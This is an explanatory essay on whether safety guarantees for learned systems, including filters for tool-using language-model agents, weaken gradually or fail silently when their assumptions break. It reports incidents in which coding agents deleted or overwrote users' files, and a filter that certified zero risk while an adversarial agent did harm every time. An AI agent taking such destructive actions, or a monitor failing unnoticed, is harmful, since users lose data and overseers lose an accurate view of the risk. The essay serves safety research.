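# Should a safety guarantee degrade gracefully or fail loudly outside its assumptions?

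## What a safety guarantee promises and what it assumes

A safety guarantee is a statement of the form "if these assumptions hold, harm stays within this limit". Engineers have long worked to such limits for bridges, aircraft and reactors, and researchers now try to derive them for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data. An assumption is a condition on the world, the data or the model that the guarantee depends on. Assumptions do fail in use. Some guarantees then weaken by an amount we can calculate, while others no longer set any limit, and the people who rely on them may not find out.

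In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) built a small file system to test software agents. These are programs in which a language model takes a goal in plain language and pursues it by calling tools one at a time. The agent can read, write, delete, send, change permissions or halt, and halting hands control to a person. A task ends after at most ten executed calls. They set a risk budget of 5%, which is the highest allowed chance that the agent does irreversible harm before the task ends. If we simplify the harm to deleting the wrong files, the result is a certificate that the agent will delete the wrong files in at most 5% of tasks. That limit may no longer hold if the file system starts to behave differently.

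### Where the 5% comes from

The certificate is based on a reachability analysis, which computes which states a system can get into, or which states lead to harm, within a given time. Suppose an agent can do damage in two steps, first giving itself write permission in a protected folder and then deleting the contents, and each call takes effect with probability 0.9. With only one call left, no agent can get from the start to the damage. With two calls left, the worst agent does the damage only if both take effect, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With three, one call can fail and the probability rises to 0.972. The analysis works backwards from the harm, one call at a time, assuming the agent always takes the most dangerous action available.

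A safety filter limits the available actions by checking each proposed action and replacing or blocking the unsafe ones. In the toy example, refusing the permission change closes the only route to damage, so 0.972 becomes 0. When Baheri and Wei put language models behind their filter, a refused call did not run and the model could try again, but a fourth consecutive refusal ended the task. Because the calculation already allows for the worst agent, the same bound covers any model that works behind the filter.

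Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of earlier tasks, with a margin for sampling error. An unrepresentative batch of logs could still put the estimates off by more than that margin, and they accept a 5% chance of that too. The full guarantee is therefore that, with 95% confidence over the draw of the logs, no agent behind the filter does harm in more than 5% of tasks.

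### The conditional form

The certificate guarantees that P(harm) ≤ 5% if A is true, where A is all the assumptions together. If A is false, this conditional is still true, but nothing about P(harm) follows from it. So when the file system changes and makes A false, the certificate has not been refuted, but it no longer applies to this file system. The real rate of wrong deletions could be anything from 0% to 100%, while the printed figure is still 5%.

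Proofs about AI systems take the same conditional form. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, provides a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". The conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold, but the proof does not show how likely they are to hold.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) writes a safety guarantee as a contract that a property Γ holds with probability p if the environment satisfies an assumption A. It chains three contracts together for a care robot. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the rules, another checks that the robot is in a situation its certification covers, and a third controls its movements. Each layer assumes what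 the previous one guarantees. This lets engineers certify the parts separately, but once the robot leaves the certified conditions, every guarantee further down the chain is void.

The assumption that fails can be a small one. In July 2025 a product manager asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed and overwrote all but one of the files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. A news story in the database explains that on Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file, so each file replaced the last. No certificate covered this agent. Baheri and Wei's guarantee would have required its designers to list the possible outcomes of every call. If they had listed only "the folder now exists" for the create command, leaving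 out the failure would have broken the guarantee, whereas adding outcomes that never happen would only have loosened the bound.

### Assumptions about dynamics, data and harm

That missing outcome is an assumption about dynamics, meaning how the world responds to what the system does. Baheri and Wei make several more. The filter tracks a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent holds write permission, and these must capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Halting must always be possible and safe. The file system must respond to a command the same way no matter who issued it. Assumptions about dynamics also cover the machine's settings. Fortune (2026) reported on a developer whose agent erased a live production system instead of removing duplicates, because a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to mix up the two.

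A safety guarantee can also assume limits on an agent's permissions. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux traced most cases to users who had given the agent full access and run it without a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what an agent can touch. The model tried to point the variable for the user's home directory at a temporary folder and deleted the home directory by mistake. Any guarantee that relied on the sandbox stopped applying once the user turned it off. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI also said that the deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, but this states the company's intention without giving a guaranteed bound on the risk.

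Some assumptions concern where the data came from. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) defines a learned component's failure rate relative to an operational profile, which lists the possible inputs and the probability of each. The failure rate is the total probability of the inputs that the component gets wrong, so the same component can have different failure rates under different profiles.

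Suppose the file agent deletes the wrong files in 2% of tasks in ordinary folders and in 32% of tasks in folders that contain links to other folders. If nine tasks in ten involve ordinary folders, the overall rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. The office then reorganises its files, and only six tasks in ten involve ordinary folders. The overall rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 32% = 14%, even though the agent is no worse than before at either kind of folder. This change in the mix of folders is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or calibrate a system and the data it processes in use.

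Total variation distance measures the shift. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the example, the probability that the folder contains links rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and no other event's probability changes by more, so the distance is 0.3. A quicker way to calculate it, which Baheri and Wei use in their appendix, is to halve the sum of the absolute differences over all the outcomes, here (0.3 + 0.3) / 2. The distance also limits how much the risk can grow, because "the agent deletes the wrong files" is itself an event. If the agent's error rate within each kind of folder stays the same, the probability of a wrong deletion can rise by at most 0.3, which puts it at no more than 35% after the reorganisation. The true figure is 14%. The bound is correct but loose, as is common with bounds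 that must cover every possible event.

Deployment can itself cause the shift. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same driving conditions. But once human drivers are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the estimate might no longer hold.

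The definition of harm is also an assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues build a guarantee from a world model, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the specification holds relative to the world model. If the specification leaves something out, the proof is still valid. In Baheri and Wei's sandbox, harm means either changing permissions in the production folder before getting confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or deleting something elsewhere and then sending. Someone who loses a folder of photographs to a deletion outside production, with nothing sent afterwards, has suffered a harm that the certificate doesn't cover.

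Mistakes about harm are also harder to handle than the others. A designer can at least ask how large a distribution shift or an error in estimated probabilities is, because both can be measured as distances. There is no obvious way to measure the error in a specification that omits photographs. No safeguard will trigger either, because every component is working as specified.

### How much survives, and who finds out

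Whether a safety guarantee degrades gracefully and whether it fails loudly are separate questions. The first is how much of the promise still holds when an assumption fails, and the second is whether anyone learns of the failure in time to act.

Let *d* measure how wrong an assumption is. A guarantee degrades gracefully if it comes with a known function B(*d*) such that the probability of harm is at most B(*d*) whenever the assumption is wrong by no more than *d*. For the reorganised office, B(*d*) = 5% + *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance. A designer who expects some shift can allow for it in advance, for instance by issuing the certificate at 8% to cover distances up to 0.03, which is then the guarantee's tolerance. At a distance of 0.95 the bound reaches 100% and is vacuous, since no probability can exceed 100%.

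By contrast, a certificate that assumes no folder contains a link becomes a void guarantee if even one folder does. The assumption is then false, and there is no function to fall back on. Wrong deletions may well remain rare, but the certificate no longer gives any reason to think so.

Either description can apply whether or not anyone finds out, so there are four cases. The aircraft and traffic light examples below come from Saltzer and Kaashoek's textbook *Principles of Computer System Design* (2009).

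| | Announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened | A three-engine aircraft loses one engine and a cockpit warning lights up. It can still fly safely, only more slowly and with less manoeuvrability. | A computer keeps every file on two disks. One disk died last month and nobody has looked. The files are all there, but the next disk failure will destroy them. |
| Void | A traffic light's controller detects a fault in its own sequence and blinks red in all directions. Drivers can see that the normal signals no longer apply. | A smoke alarm's battery has run out without a warning beep. The household sleeps as if the alarm worked. |

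A guarantee with an excellent formula can end up in the same cell as the two disks, because B(*d*) helps only if somebody measures *d*. If nobody does, the office goes on reading 5% from the certificate when the formula now allows 35%. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe the hardware version of this problem as one of the most common design mistakes. Engineers add spare capacity and then do not monitor how much of it has been lost. When such systems fail, they write, investigators invariably find earlier failures that the system had absorbed and nobody had repaired.

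Both designs try to avoid a guarantee that stops holding without any warning. Baheri and Wei give a clear example. Alongside their own filter, they tested a "plug-in" filter, which treats the probabilities estimated from the logs as exact. The logs came from a competent agent that never did anything dangerous, so the plug-in filter gave the hazards a probability of zero, forbade nothing and certified zero risk. It still certified zero risk when an adversarial agent running behind it did harm every time.

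A failure signal counts as loud only if it arrives before the damage is done. Gemini CLI reported an "unacceptable, irreversible failure" after the files were already gone. Detecting a failed assumption earlier is a large subject of its own. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues list graceful degradation of their contracts, as conditions drift after deployment, among the open problems for language-model agents.

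### A guarantee is not the same as performance

Engineers usually apply "graceful degradation" to a system that keeps working, but less well, after something breaks. This is different from a guarantee that degrades, and either can occur without the other.

The simplest filter in Baheri and Wei's paper permits only halting. Its certified risk is zero under any budget, and they call it "safe and useless". One of their test models, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, came close to this in practice. It began every task with a forbidden permission change and always halted safely, so the guarantee held even though the model never completed a task.

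The plug-in filter, by contrast, had a void certificate, but 99% of tasks succeeded with the competent agent behind it, the same rate as with the filter whose certificate was sound. Someone monitoring the success rate, or even the number of accidents, could not have told the two filters apart until a less well-behaved agent was used. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that a guarantee still holds, and a system that has stopped working may still fully satisfy its guarantee.

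### The engineering vocabulary of failure

Engineers have terms for much of this, but they apply them to components rather than guarantees. A fail-fast component reports at once that something has gone wrong, which is the nearest match to failing loudly. A fail-silent component delivers either correct service or none. A fail-safe component replaces wrong outputs with ones known to be acceptable, if not ideal, like the blinking red light. A fault-tolerant system keeps working when some of its parts fail.

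The term "fail-silent" is easily confused with failing silently. Engineers call a component fail-silent if it goes quiet when it fails, which is desirable because it then doesn't spread wrong values. A guarantee fails silently when it stops holding and nothing alerts anyone relying on it. A fail-silent component can also fail unnoticed because, as Saltzer and Kaashoek note, it can be hard to tell a component that has stopped from one that is merely slow.

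Saltzer and Kaashoek also point out that a fail-fast component that correctly reports its output as doubtful has met its specification, so it has not failed. In the same way, a designer can replace the promise "harm stays within 5%" with "either harm stays within 5%, or an alarm sounds in time to stop". The new promise holds even after failures that would break the old one. But it still depends on assumptions, which now include that the alarm works. Saltzer and Kaashoek add that fail-fast components can fail by not noticing their own errors.

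## Worst-case guarantees that weaken as disturbances grow

Designers can handle a wrong assumption with an alarm, or they can allow for the error in the proof itself, so that the guarantee still holds when the model is somewhat wrong. Control engineers do the latter for drones, robots and vehicles by representing the model error as a disturbance, an unknown push of limited size, and proving that the machine stays safe under any push within the limit. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two most widely used families of methods, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and control barrier functions. Both lead to a safety filter, but they differ in how much of the guarantee remains once a disturbance exceeds the limit.

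### Safety as a game against the disturbance

Baheri and Wei's reachability analysis assumed the most dangerous agent, while the robust version for machines assumes a controller that acts as well as it can in the worst possible environment.

For a drone that must not hit the floor, the state is its height and vertical speed. The failure set is the set of states to avoid, which here means every state below floor level. The controller chooses the thrust, up to the motors' maximum. The disturbance covers everything the model leaves out, such as wind, and can have any size up to D. The analysis assumes that the disturbance takes the most harmful value at every moment. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the disturbance can depend on what the controller has done so far but not on what it will do later.

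The value function V gives, for each state, the smallest clearance above the floor that the drone will ever have if both sides play perfectly. If V is zero or more, the controller can keep the drone off the floor whatever the disturbance does. If V is negative, the worst disturbance forces a crash. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the equation that V must satisfy:

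V(now) = min { clearance now, max over controls of (min over disturbances of V(next)) }

To solve the equation, we set V to the present clearance at every state and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass accounts for one more time step, and for many systems the values eventually stop changing. The states where V is zero or more then form the safe set.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) use V as a filter in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*. While V is positive, any controller may fly the drone, even one that is still learning. When V falls to zero, the filter takes over and applies the action that raises V most under the worst disturbance. In one test, they started a real drone in mid-air with an untrained controller, which let it drop. The filter stopped its fall near the floor and kept intervening. After about a minute, the controller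 had learned to roughly follow its target height, and the drone had not crashed.

### How the safe set shrinks

We can work out V for the drone by hand. Suppose full thrust can slow a fall at 4 m/s² in still air, and the disturbance can add a downward acceleration of up to D m/s². In the worst case the drone brakes at 4 − D, so it needs v² / (2 × (4 − D)) metres to stop from a falling speed of v. V is its height minus that distance.

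| Disturbance limit D (m/s²) | Height needed when falling at 2 m/s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m |
| 1.5 | 0.8 m |
| 3 | 2.0 m |
| 3.5 | 4.0 m |
| 4 or more | no height is enough |

Fisac and colleagues flew their drones between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m apart. With a disturbance limit of 3.5, falling at 2 m/s would be unsafe anywhere in such a room. Above 4, the safe set is empty because the disturbance can overpower the motors, and even a hovering drone will end up on the floor.

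A cautious limit therefore restricts how the drone can move, but the guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low. Fisac and colleagues warn that a limit which doesn't capture the real error "can end all safety guarantees". Suppose the engineers choose 1.5. The filter then lets the drone fall at 2 m/s until it is 0.8 m from the floor. If the true disturbance is 2.5, stopping takes 1.33 m and the drone hits the floor at about 1.3 m/s. The certificate fully covers disturbances up to 1.5 but includes no figure for 2.5.

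This guarantee has a tolerance but does not degrade gracefully beyond it. Engineers could compute V for several values of D to see how much worse each state becomes. But that would not help the drone at 0.8 m, because a filter built for D = 1.5 has already let it drop below the height it would need under a stronger disturbance.

### Barrier functions and the size of the intrusion

Solving the game for every state takes a lot of computation when there are many variables. A control barrier function replaces this calculation with a condition that the filter checks only at the current state. The designer picks a function h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Wang and colleagues point out that many functions can qualify, and that their safe sets are often smaller than the largest possible one.

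Let h be a robot's distance from a line on the floor that it should not cross. The filter enforces

dh/dt ≥ −αh

which limits how fast the robot may approach. With α = 2 per second, it may approach at up to 2 m/s from 1 m away, at 0.2 m/s from 10 cm away, and not at all once it is on the line. If the condition always holds, h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero from a positive start.

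Now let something push the robot towards the line at up to δ metres per second, such as wheels slipping on a wet slope. The filter still enforces its condition on the commanded motion, but the real motion satisfies only

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ

Define η = h + δ/α. Since δ/α is constant, η changes at the same rate as h, and substituting h = η − δ/α gives dη/dt ≥ −αη. This is the original condition with η in place of h, so η stays at zero or above if it starts there. Therefore

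h ≥ −δ/α

With α = 2 and δ = 0.5 m/s, the robot goes at most 0.25 m over the line, because at that distance the filter commands a retreat at 0.5 m/s, which exactly cancels the push.

Kolathaya and Ames (2018) developed this property for barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. A system is input-to-state safe if a disturbance can push it out of the safe set but not out of a slightly larger set, whose size depends on the disturbance. Here δ/α corresponds to the function B(*d*) from the previous section, except that δ/α limits a distance instead of a probability.

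The designer can also build in a tolerance D by enforcing dh/dt ≥ −αh + D. The same derivation then shows that the intrusion is zero while δ is at most D, and at most (δ − D)/α above that. For D = 0.3 m/s:

| Disturbance δ (m/s) | Largest intrusion, no tolerance | Largest intrusion, D = 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 m | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.50 m | 0.35 m |

The tolerance is equivalent to moving the line back by D/α, or 0.15 m. The robot loses that strip of floor even when nothing pushes it. In return, the guarantee holds fully for disturbances up to 0.3 m/s and weakens steadily above that, whereas the drone's guarantee stopped at its limit.

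Not every barrier function gives this result. Kolathaya and Ames describe a system whose state x must stay at or below 2 and which, without disturbances, is safe with no control action. The disturbance is multiplied by x², so its effect grows as the state moves into the unsafe region. Solving their equation shows that, starting from x = 2 with a constant disturbance of 1, the state becomes infinite after about 0.7 time units. They fix this by adding a control term that pushes back harder where the disturbance has more effect, which keeps the state below 2.25 under the same disturbance. A filter that is provably safe without disturbances may therefore not degrade gracefully, so the designer has to establish this property for each system.

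A stronger extra push reduces the worst-case intrusion but can move the system further from the original controller's target. In general the intrusion is at most εδ²/(4α), where a smaller ε means a stronger push. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with δ = 3 and α = 1. Reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 cuts the bound on the intrusion from 2.25 to 0.225. By the paper's equations, it also moves the point where the system settles from 2 to 11, while the original controller's target was 1. The paper proposes letting ε vary, so that the filter pushes hard near the boundary and gently elsewhere.

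The other way to tighten the guarantee is to reduce δ. In *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety*, Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2020) measure model error by its effect on dh/dt, since only that effect matters for the guarantee. If a learned correction predicts dh/dt more accurately, the remaining prediction error replaces δ. Halving the robot's error from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s would halve its intrusion to 0.125 m. But the prediction error must stay within its limit in the states the robot actually visits, and Taylor and colleagues list distribution shift among the reasons learned models fall short.

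### A truck that brakes late

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of the theory on a full-size automated truck without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s, with a target gap of 25 m, until the leader braked hard. The researchers fed the truck a recording of the leader's motion so that the runs were comparable. The value h is the actual gap minus a minimum safe gap that depends on both vehicles' speeds.

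A plain barrier filter kept h above zero in simulation but consistently failed on the road. The real brakes responded late, and the truck's acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². The researchers set δ to 4.5 m/s², redesigned the filter and tried nine settings of ε with three runs each. Five of the settings show the pattern:

| Setting of ε | Guaranteed lower limit on h | Lowest h observed | Extra following distance |
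|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, strong push | −40.50 m | +22.09 m | 25.43 m |
| Constant, weak push | −202.50 m | +1.02 m | 4.69 m |
| Varying, 0.8 at the boundary | −7.01 m | +0.78 m | 4.34 m |
| Varying, 0.5 at the boundary | −4.38 m | +0.35 m | 4.70 m |
| Varying more steeply, 0.5 at the boundary | −3.80 m | −1.27 m | 2.22 m |

The truck stayed within the guaranteed limit in all nine settings, and in five of them it also met the original requirement that h stay above zero. Alan and colleagues call the guarantees with constant ε "nearly meaningless", and one of them, a limit of −202.50 m, excludes nothing that could happen on a road. Yet the truck behaved almost exactly the same with that guarantee as with one of −7.01 m. The deepest intrusion occurred in the setting with the tightest guarantee, −3.80 m. The formula describes the worst disturbance of the assumed size, so it is a poor guide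 to what happens in an ordinary run.

The value of δ is the weakest part of the argument. It came from mismatches measured on this truck in this manoeuvre, plus a small margin. Worn brakes or a steep hill could produce a larger mismatch, and the formula accounts for that only if someone measures the new value.

### Where the smooth weakening ends

The formula h ≥ −δ/α assumes that the machine can always carry out the filter's commands. Suppose the robot at the line can retreat at no more than 0.4 m/s. A push of 0.39 m/s carries it 0.195 m over the line, where its retreat balances the push. A push of 0.41 m/s exceeds its top retreat speed, so it drifts further in for as long as the push lasts, and the condition becomes impossible to satisfy once it is more than 0.2 m past the line. This small increase in the push therefore removes any limit on the intrusion.

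Changing α or adding a tolerance would not change the point at which the guarantee suddenly fails, because both affect where the robot starts to retreat but not how fast it can go. The drone's safe set vanished for the same reason, when the disturbance became stronger than the motors.

A robot with limited braking can violate the condition even without a disturbance. With α = 2, a robot 2 m from the line is allowed to approach at 4 m/s. It must then brake at 8 m/s² to keep satisfying the condition. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², it stops 0.67 m past the line, although the formula is supposed to prevent it from ever crossing.

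The guarantee in the truck paper rests on a theorem that assumes unlimited control inputs. The paper lists saturation, where a command exceeds what the hardware can deliver, as one source of the disturbance, but this kind of disturbance grows with the command. If the brakes can deliver 8 m/s², a command of 12 leaves a mismatch of 4, and a command of 20 leaves a mismatch of 12. No fixed δ covers that unless the command is also limited. A sounder approach is to derive the barrier function from a reachability analysis, which can include limits on both control and disturbance, as *From Space to Time* (2025) notes. The safe set is then smaller because it excludes states from which the machine could not brake in time, and it shrinks further as D grows.

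Harm can also increase abruptly as the intrusion grows. Crossing a painted line by 10 cm may not matter, but the drone crashes if its path would take it 10 cm below floor level. If a wall stands 0.3 m behind the robot's line, the filter without a tolerance rules out a collision for pushes up to 0.6 m/s. For faster pushes, it still limits how far the robot crosses the line, but not tightly enough to rule out hitting the wall.

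The truck's guarantee has this problem even at the disturbance it was designed for. By the paper's formula, the minimum safe gap is 2 m once both vehicles have stopped, so an intrusion of 4.38 m would mean hitting the vehicle ahead. With that setting, the guarantee rules out a collision at standstill only for mismatches up to about 1.9 m/s², less than half of what the researchers measured. The truck kept its distance in the tests, but the guarantee did not rule out a crash. A bound on h is useful for safety only if the designer has left enough space between h = 0 and the accident to absorb the intrusion.

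### Adjusting the bound in flight

All these guarantees need a limit on the disturbance, and a designer who picks it in advance can set it too high or too low. Fisac and colleagues let their drone revise the limit while flying. The drone compares its measured acceleration with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a sample of the disturbance. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function and its uncertainty, turns these samples into a 95% range for the disturbance in every state. The computer then solves the reachability game again with the new ranges.

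In one flight the drone started by assuming disturbances of up to ±1.5 m/s² everywhere, a cautious limit. After ten seconds of data it computed a larger safe set, which was too generous. The drone soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the new range, and the filter kept it away from the floor. With twenty seconds of data it computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the first. The drone then went back to following its target, and uncertainty about the model did not trigger the filter again.

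Solving the game took about two seconds, long enough for a drone to hit the floor, so the framework includes a faster check. It continually updates the probability that the disturbance in the current state lies within the assumed range. If that probability drops below a threshold, the filter takes over, even when V is well above zero.

A theorem in the same paper justifies retreating early. The drone can stay safe even if the disturbance limit is wrong in some places, as long as the limit holds along one contour of V (a surface on which V has the same non-negative value) and the drone is on the safe side of that contour. If the model is wrong near the floor but right half a metre higher, the drone can still be safe above that height, so an error confined to one region removes only part of the safe set.

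The researchers tested the fast check with a fan. They gave a lighter drone a limit of ±2 m/s² and switched on the fan about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the check, the drone flew into the airflow and struck the ground repeatedly. With it, the drone detected the mismatch and avoided the area for the rest of the flight. They had turned off recomputing of the safe set for this test, so the improvement came entirely from the early override.

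The fast check gives a much weaker guarantee than the original analysis, showing only that, with at least the stated probability, the safe action will keep V from falling at that moment. A stronger version checks a whole contour, but the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 sample points at a time. The fan was also a fairly easy test. It stood on the floor and its effect increased as the drone descended, so the drone could encounter a weaker mismatch before the strong one. A gust that arrived at full strength just above the floor would have given the drone no warning.

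Later work speeds up the adjustment or extends it to other errors. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) makes the reachable set depend on parameters that can change during operation, and *From Space to Time* adapts learned value functions to changing disturbances. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies the idea to errors in a robot's estimate of its own position. It gives a formula for how far the safe set expands for a given estimation error, and keeps that expansion small by tuning the filter as the robot moves. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets up the game inside a learned world model, with a disturbance limit calibrated from data. In each case the guarantee still depends on how accurate the current estimate of the error is, and it doesn't cover a disturbance that grows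 faster than the estimate can adjust.

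## Risk bounds that rise with model error

The guarantees for drones and trucks assume a limit on the size of a disturbance. That assumption does not suit a file agent, whose calls either work or misfire. For such systems, designers estimate how often each outcome occurs and compute a probability of harm from those estimates. The model error is then the error in the estimates, and a simple formula gives an upper limit on how far the real risk can exceed the computed risk.

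Probabilistic reachability is the chance that a system enters an unsafe state within T steps. For the file agent, a step is one tool call, and a state is unsafe once the agent has done irreversible harm. Suppose that, for every state and action, the model's probabilities for the next state are within total variation distance ε of the real ones. Then

real risk ≤ computed risk + Tε

If the computed risk is 1%, ε is 0.5% and the task lasts 10 steps, the real risk is at most 6%. This guarantee degrades gracefully, but the bound rises faster with ε when the number of steps, T, is larger. When the office reorganised its folders, the error entered once per task and raised the bound by *d*, whereas here it enters at every step and raises the bound by Tε.

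### Why the error adds up

The proof runs the model and the real system side by side, from the same state and with the same controller.

Suppose a call works with probability 0.900 in the model and 0.895 in reality. We draw one random number between 0 and 1 and use it for both. The call works in the model if the number is below 0.900, and in reality if it is below 0.895. Each system still has its own correct probabilities, but their results differ only when the number falls between 0.895 and 0.900, which happens 0.5% of the time. The same method works for any number of outcomes, because two distributions at distance ε share 1 − ε of their probability.

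As long as the two systems have had the same history, the controller treats them identically, so the same argument applies at the next step. Each step adds at most ε to the chance that they have separated, so after T steps that chance is at most Tε. If they have not separated, they have visited the same states, and harm occurs in the real system only if it also occurs in the model. The probability of real harm is therefore at most the computed probability of harm in the model plus Tε.

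The argument works for any controller, including the most dangerous one. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) derive the same growth algebraically by showing that the error after t steps is at most the error after t − 1 steps plus a new one-step error.

### Long tasks make the bound vacuous

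The sum Tε slightly overcounts, because systems that have already separated cannot separate again. The chance that they stay together for T steps is at least (1 − ε)^T, so the exact surcharge is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove this version for any property of the first T steps. With a computed risk of 1% and ε = 0.5%, the two versions give:

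| Steps T | Bound with Tε | Bound with 1 − (1 − ε)^T |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 51% | 40.4% |
| 200 | vacuous | 64.3% |
| 1,000 | vacuous | vacuous |

A better proof cannot lower the bound in the last row. If a model predicts that harm never happens, but each call actually has a 0.5% chance of causing it, the one-step error is 0.5% and the real risk is 4.9% after 10 calls and 99.3% after 1,000. These are exactly the amounts the sharper formula adds for model error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses a similar pair of systems to show that its own bound is the best possible. (The simulation lemma is the name in reinforcement learning for bounds of this type.) According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), improvements therefore have to come from how the model is trained.

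*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025), which studies systems that can change state at any moment, notes that worst-case bounds like these approach 100% exponentially fast, while the true difference is usually much smaller. One reason is that a system adds no more error once it has stopped. The same side-by-side argument then raises the risk bound by ε times the average number of steps taken before stopping. A competent agent in Baheri and Wei's sandbox makes 4.3 calls per task on average, so with ε = 0.5% the increase would be about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 5 for the full ten calls. But a certificate that covers every controller has to allow for one that makes all ten. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) considers systems with no step limit and shows that one such bound on the chance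 of ever reaching a state is tight.

### A model of the agent's world, built from logs

To use these bounds, a designer needs a model and a limit on its error. Baheri and Wei get both from logs of earlier tasks.

Their filter tracks yes-or-no facts, called predicates, instead of the agent's whole transcript, which is too large to analyse. The sandbox has four predicates: whether the agent is in the protected folder, has write permission, has confirmation, and has already issued a destructive call. The four answers together form the state. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If it holds, the system is a controlled Markov chain.

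Baheri and Wei count how often each outcome follows each combination of state and action. The agent chooses its actions based on earlier results, so the number of observations depends on what they show. The researchers therefore fix in advance how many observations of each combination to use, take the first ones and discard the rest. If the logs contain too few observations of a combination, the method allows every possible distribution over the outcomes that the designer has listed.

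Around each estimate they draw a confidence set, which contains all the distributions that the data cannot rule out. They measure its radius in L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The radius is

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^k − 2) × R / δ ) )

where n is the number of observations, k the number of possible outcomes, R the number of combinations with more than one possible outcome, and δ the accepted chance that any confidence set misses the truth. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 96 and δ = 5%, β is 0.064, so the estimated probability of each outcome could be off by 3.2 percentage points.

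That is a large error for the Tε bound. To keep Tε at 4 percentage points over 10 steps, ε must be 0.4%, which by this formula takes about 260,000 observations of every combination. Over 1,000 steps, it takes about 2.6 billion, because the requirement grows with the square of the number of steps. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) proves a guarantee for reinforcement learning whose data requirement grows in the same way.

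### Assuming the worst at every step

Baheri and Wei need less data than this because they build the uncertainty into each step of the backward calculation instead of adding Tε at the end. The uncertainty at a step then raises the risk bound only if it could bring the agent closer to harm.

Suppose a call leads with probability 0.9 to a state where the remaining risk is 1%, and with probability 0.1 to a state where it is 20%. The estimated risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. The method then shifts a probability of 0.032, half the radius, from the safer outcome to the more dangerous one, which raises the risk to 0.868 × 1% + 0.132 × 20% = 3.5%. It does this for every permitted action, keeps the highest figure and repeats the calculation for the previous call. If a combination never appears in the logs, the method assumes it always leads to the most dangerous listed outcome.

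This kind of model is a robust Markov decision process. For each state and action, it has a set of possible distributions over next states, instead of the single distribution in an ordinary Markov decision process, and the calculation uses the worst one in the set. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) uses Wasserstein distance to build these sets for machines subject to random noise. This distance measures how far probability has to move as well as how much of it moves, so a position estimate that is off by a millimetre counts as a small error. In total variation, the same estimate can count as a complete mismatch.

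If every confidence set contains the truth, the final figure is an upper limit on the real risk for any controller that takes only permitted actions. The confidence sets depend only on the logs, so the designer can use the same logs to choose the filter. Baheri and Wei start with every action permitted, then forbid one at a time until the certified risk is within the budget. For the grid described below, they favour removals that reduce the risk most while hindering a useful agent least.

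### The certificate against a known truth

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. The agent had to cross from corner to corner in at most 16 moves without entering a 3 × 3 block in the middle. Each move slipped with probability 0.16, and the risk budget was 10%. Without a filter, the worst controller almost always entered the block.

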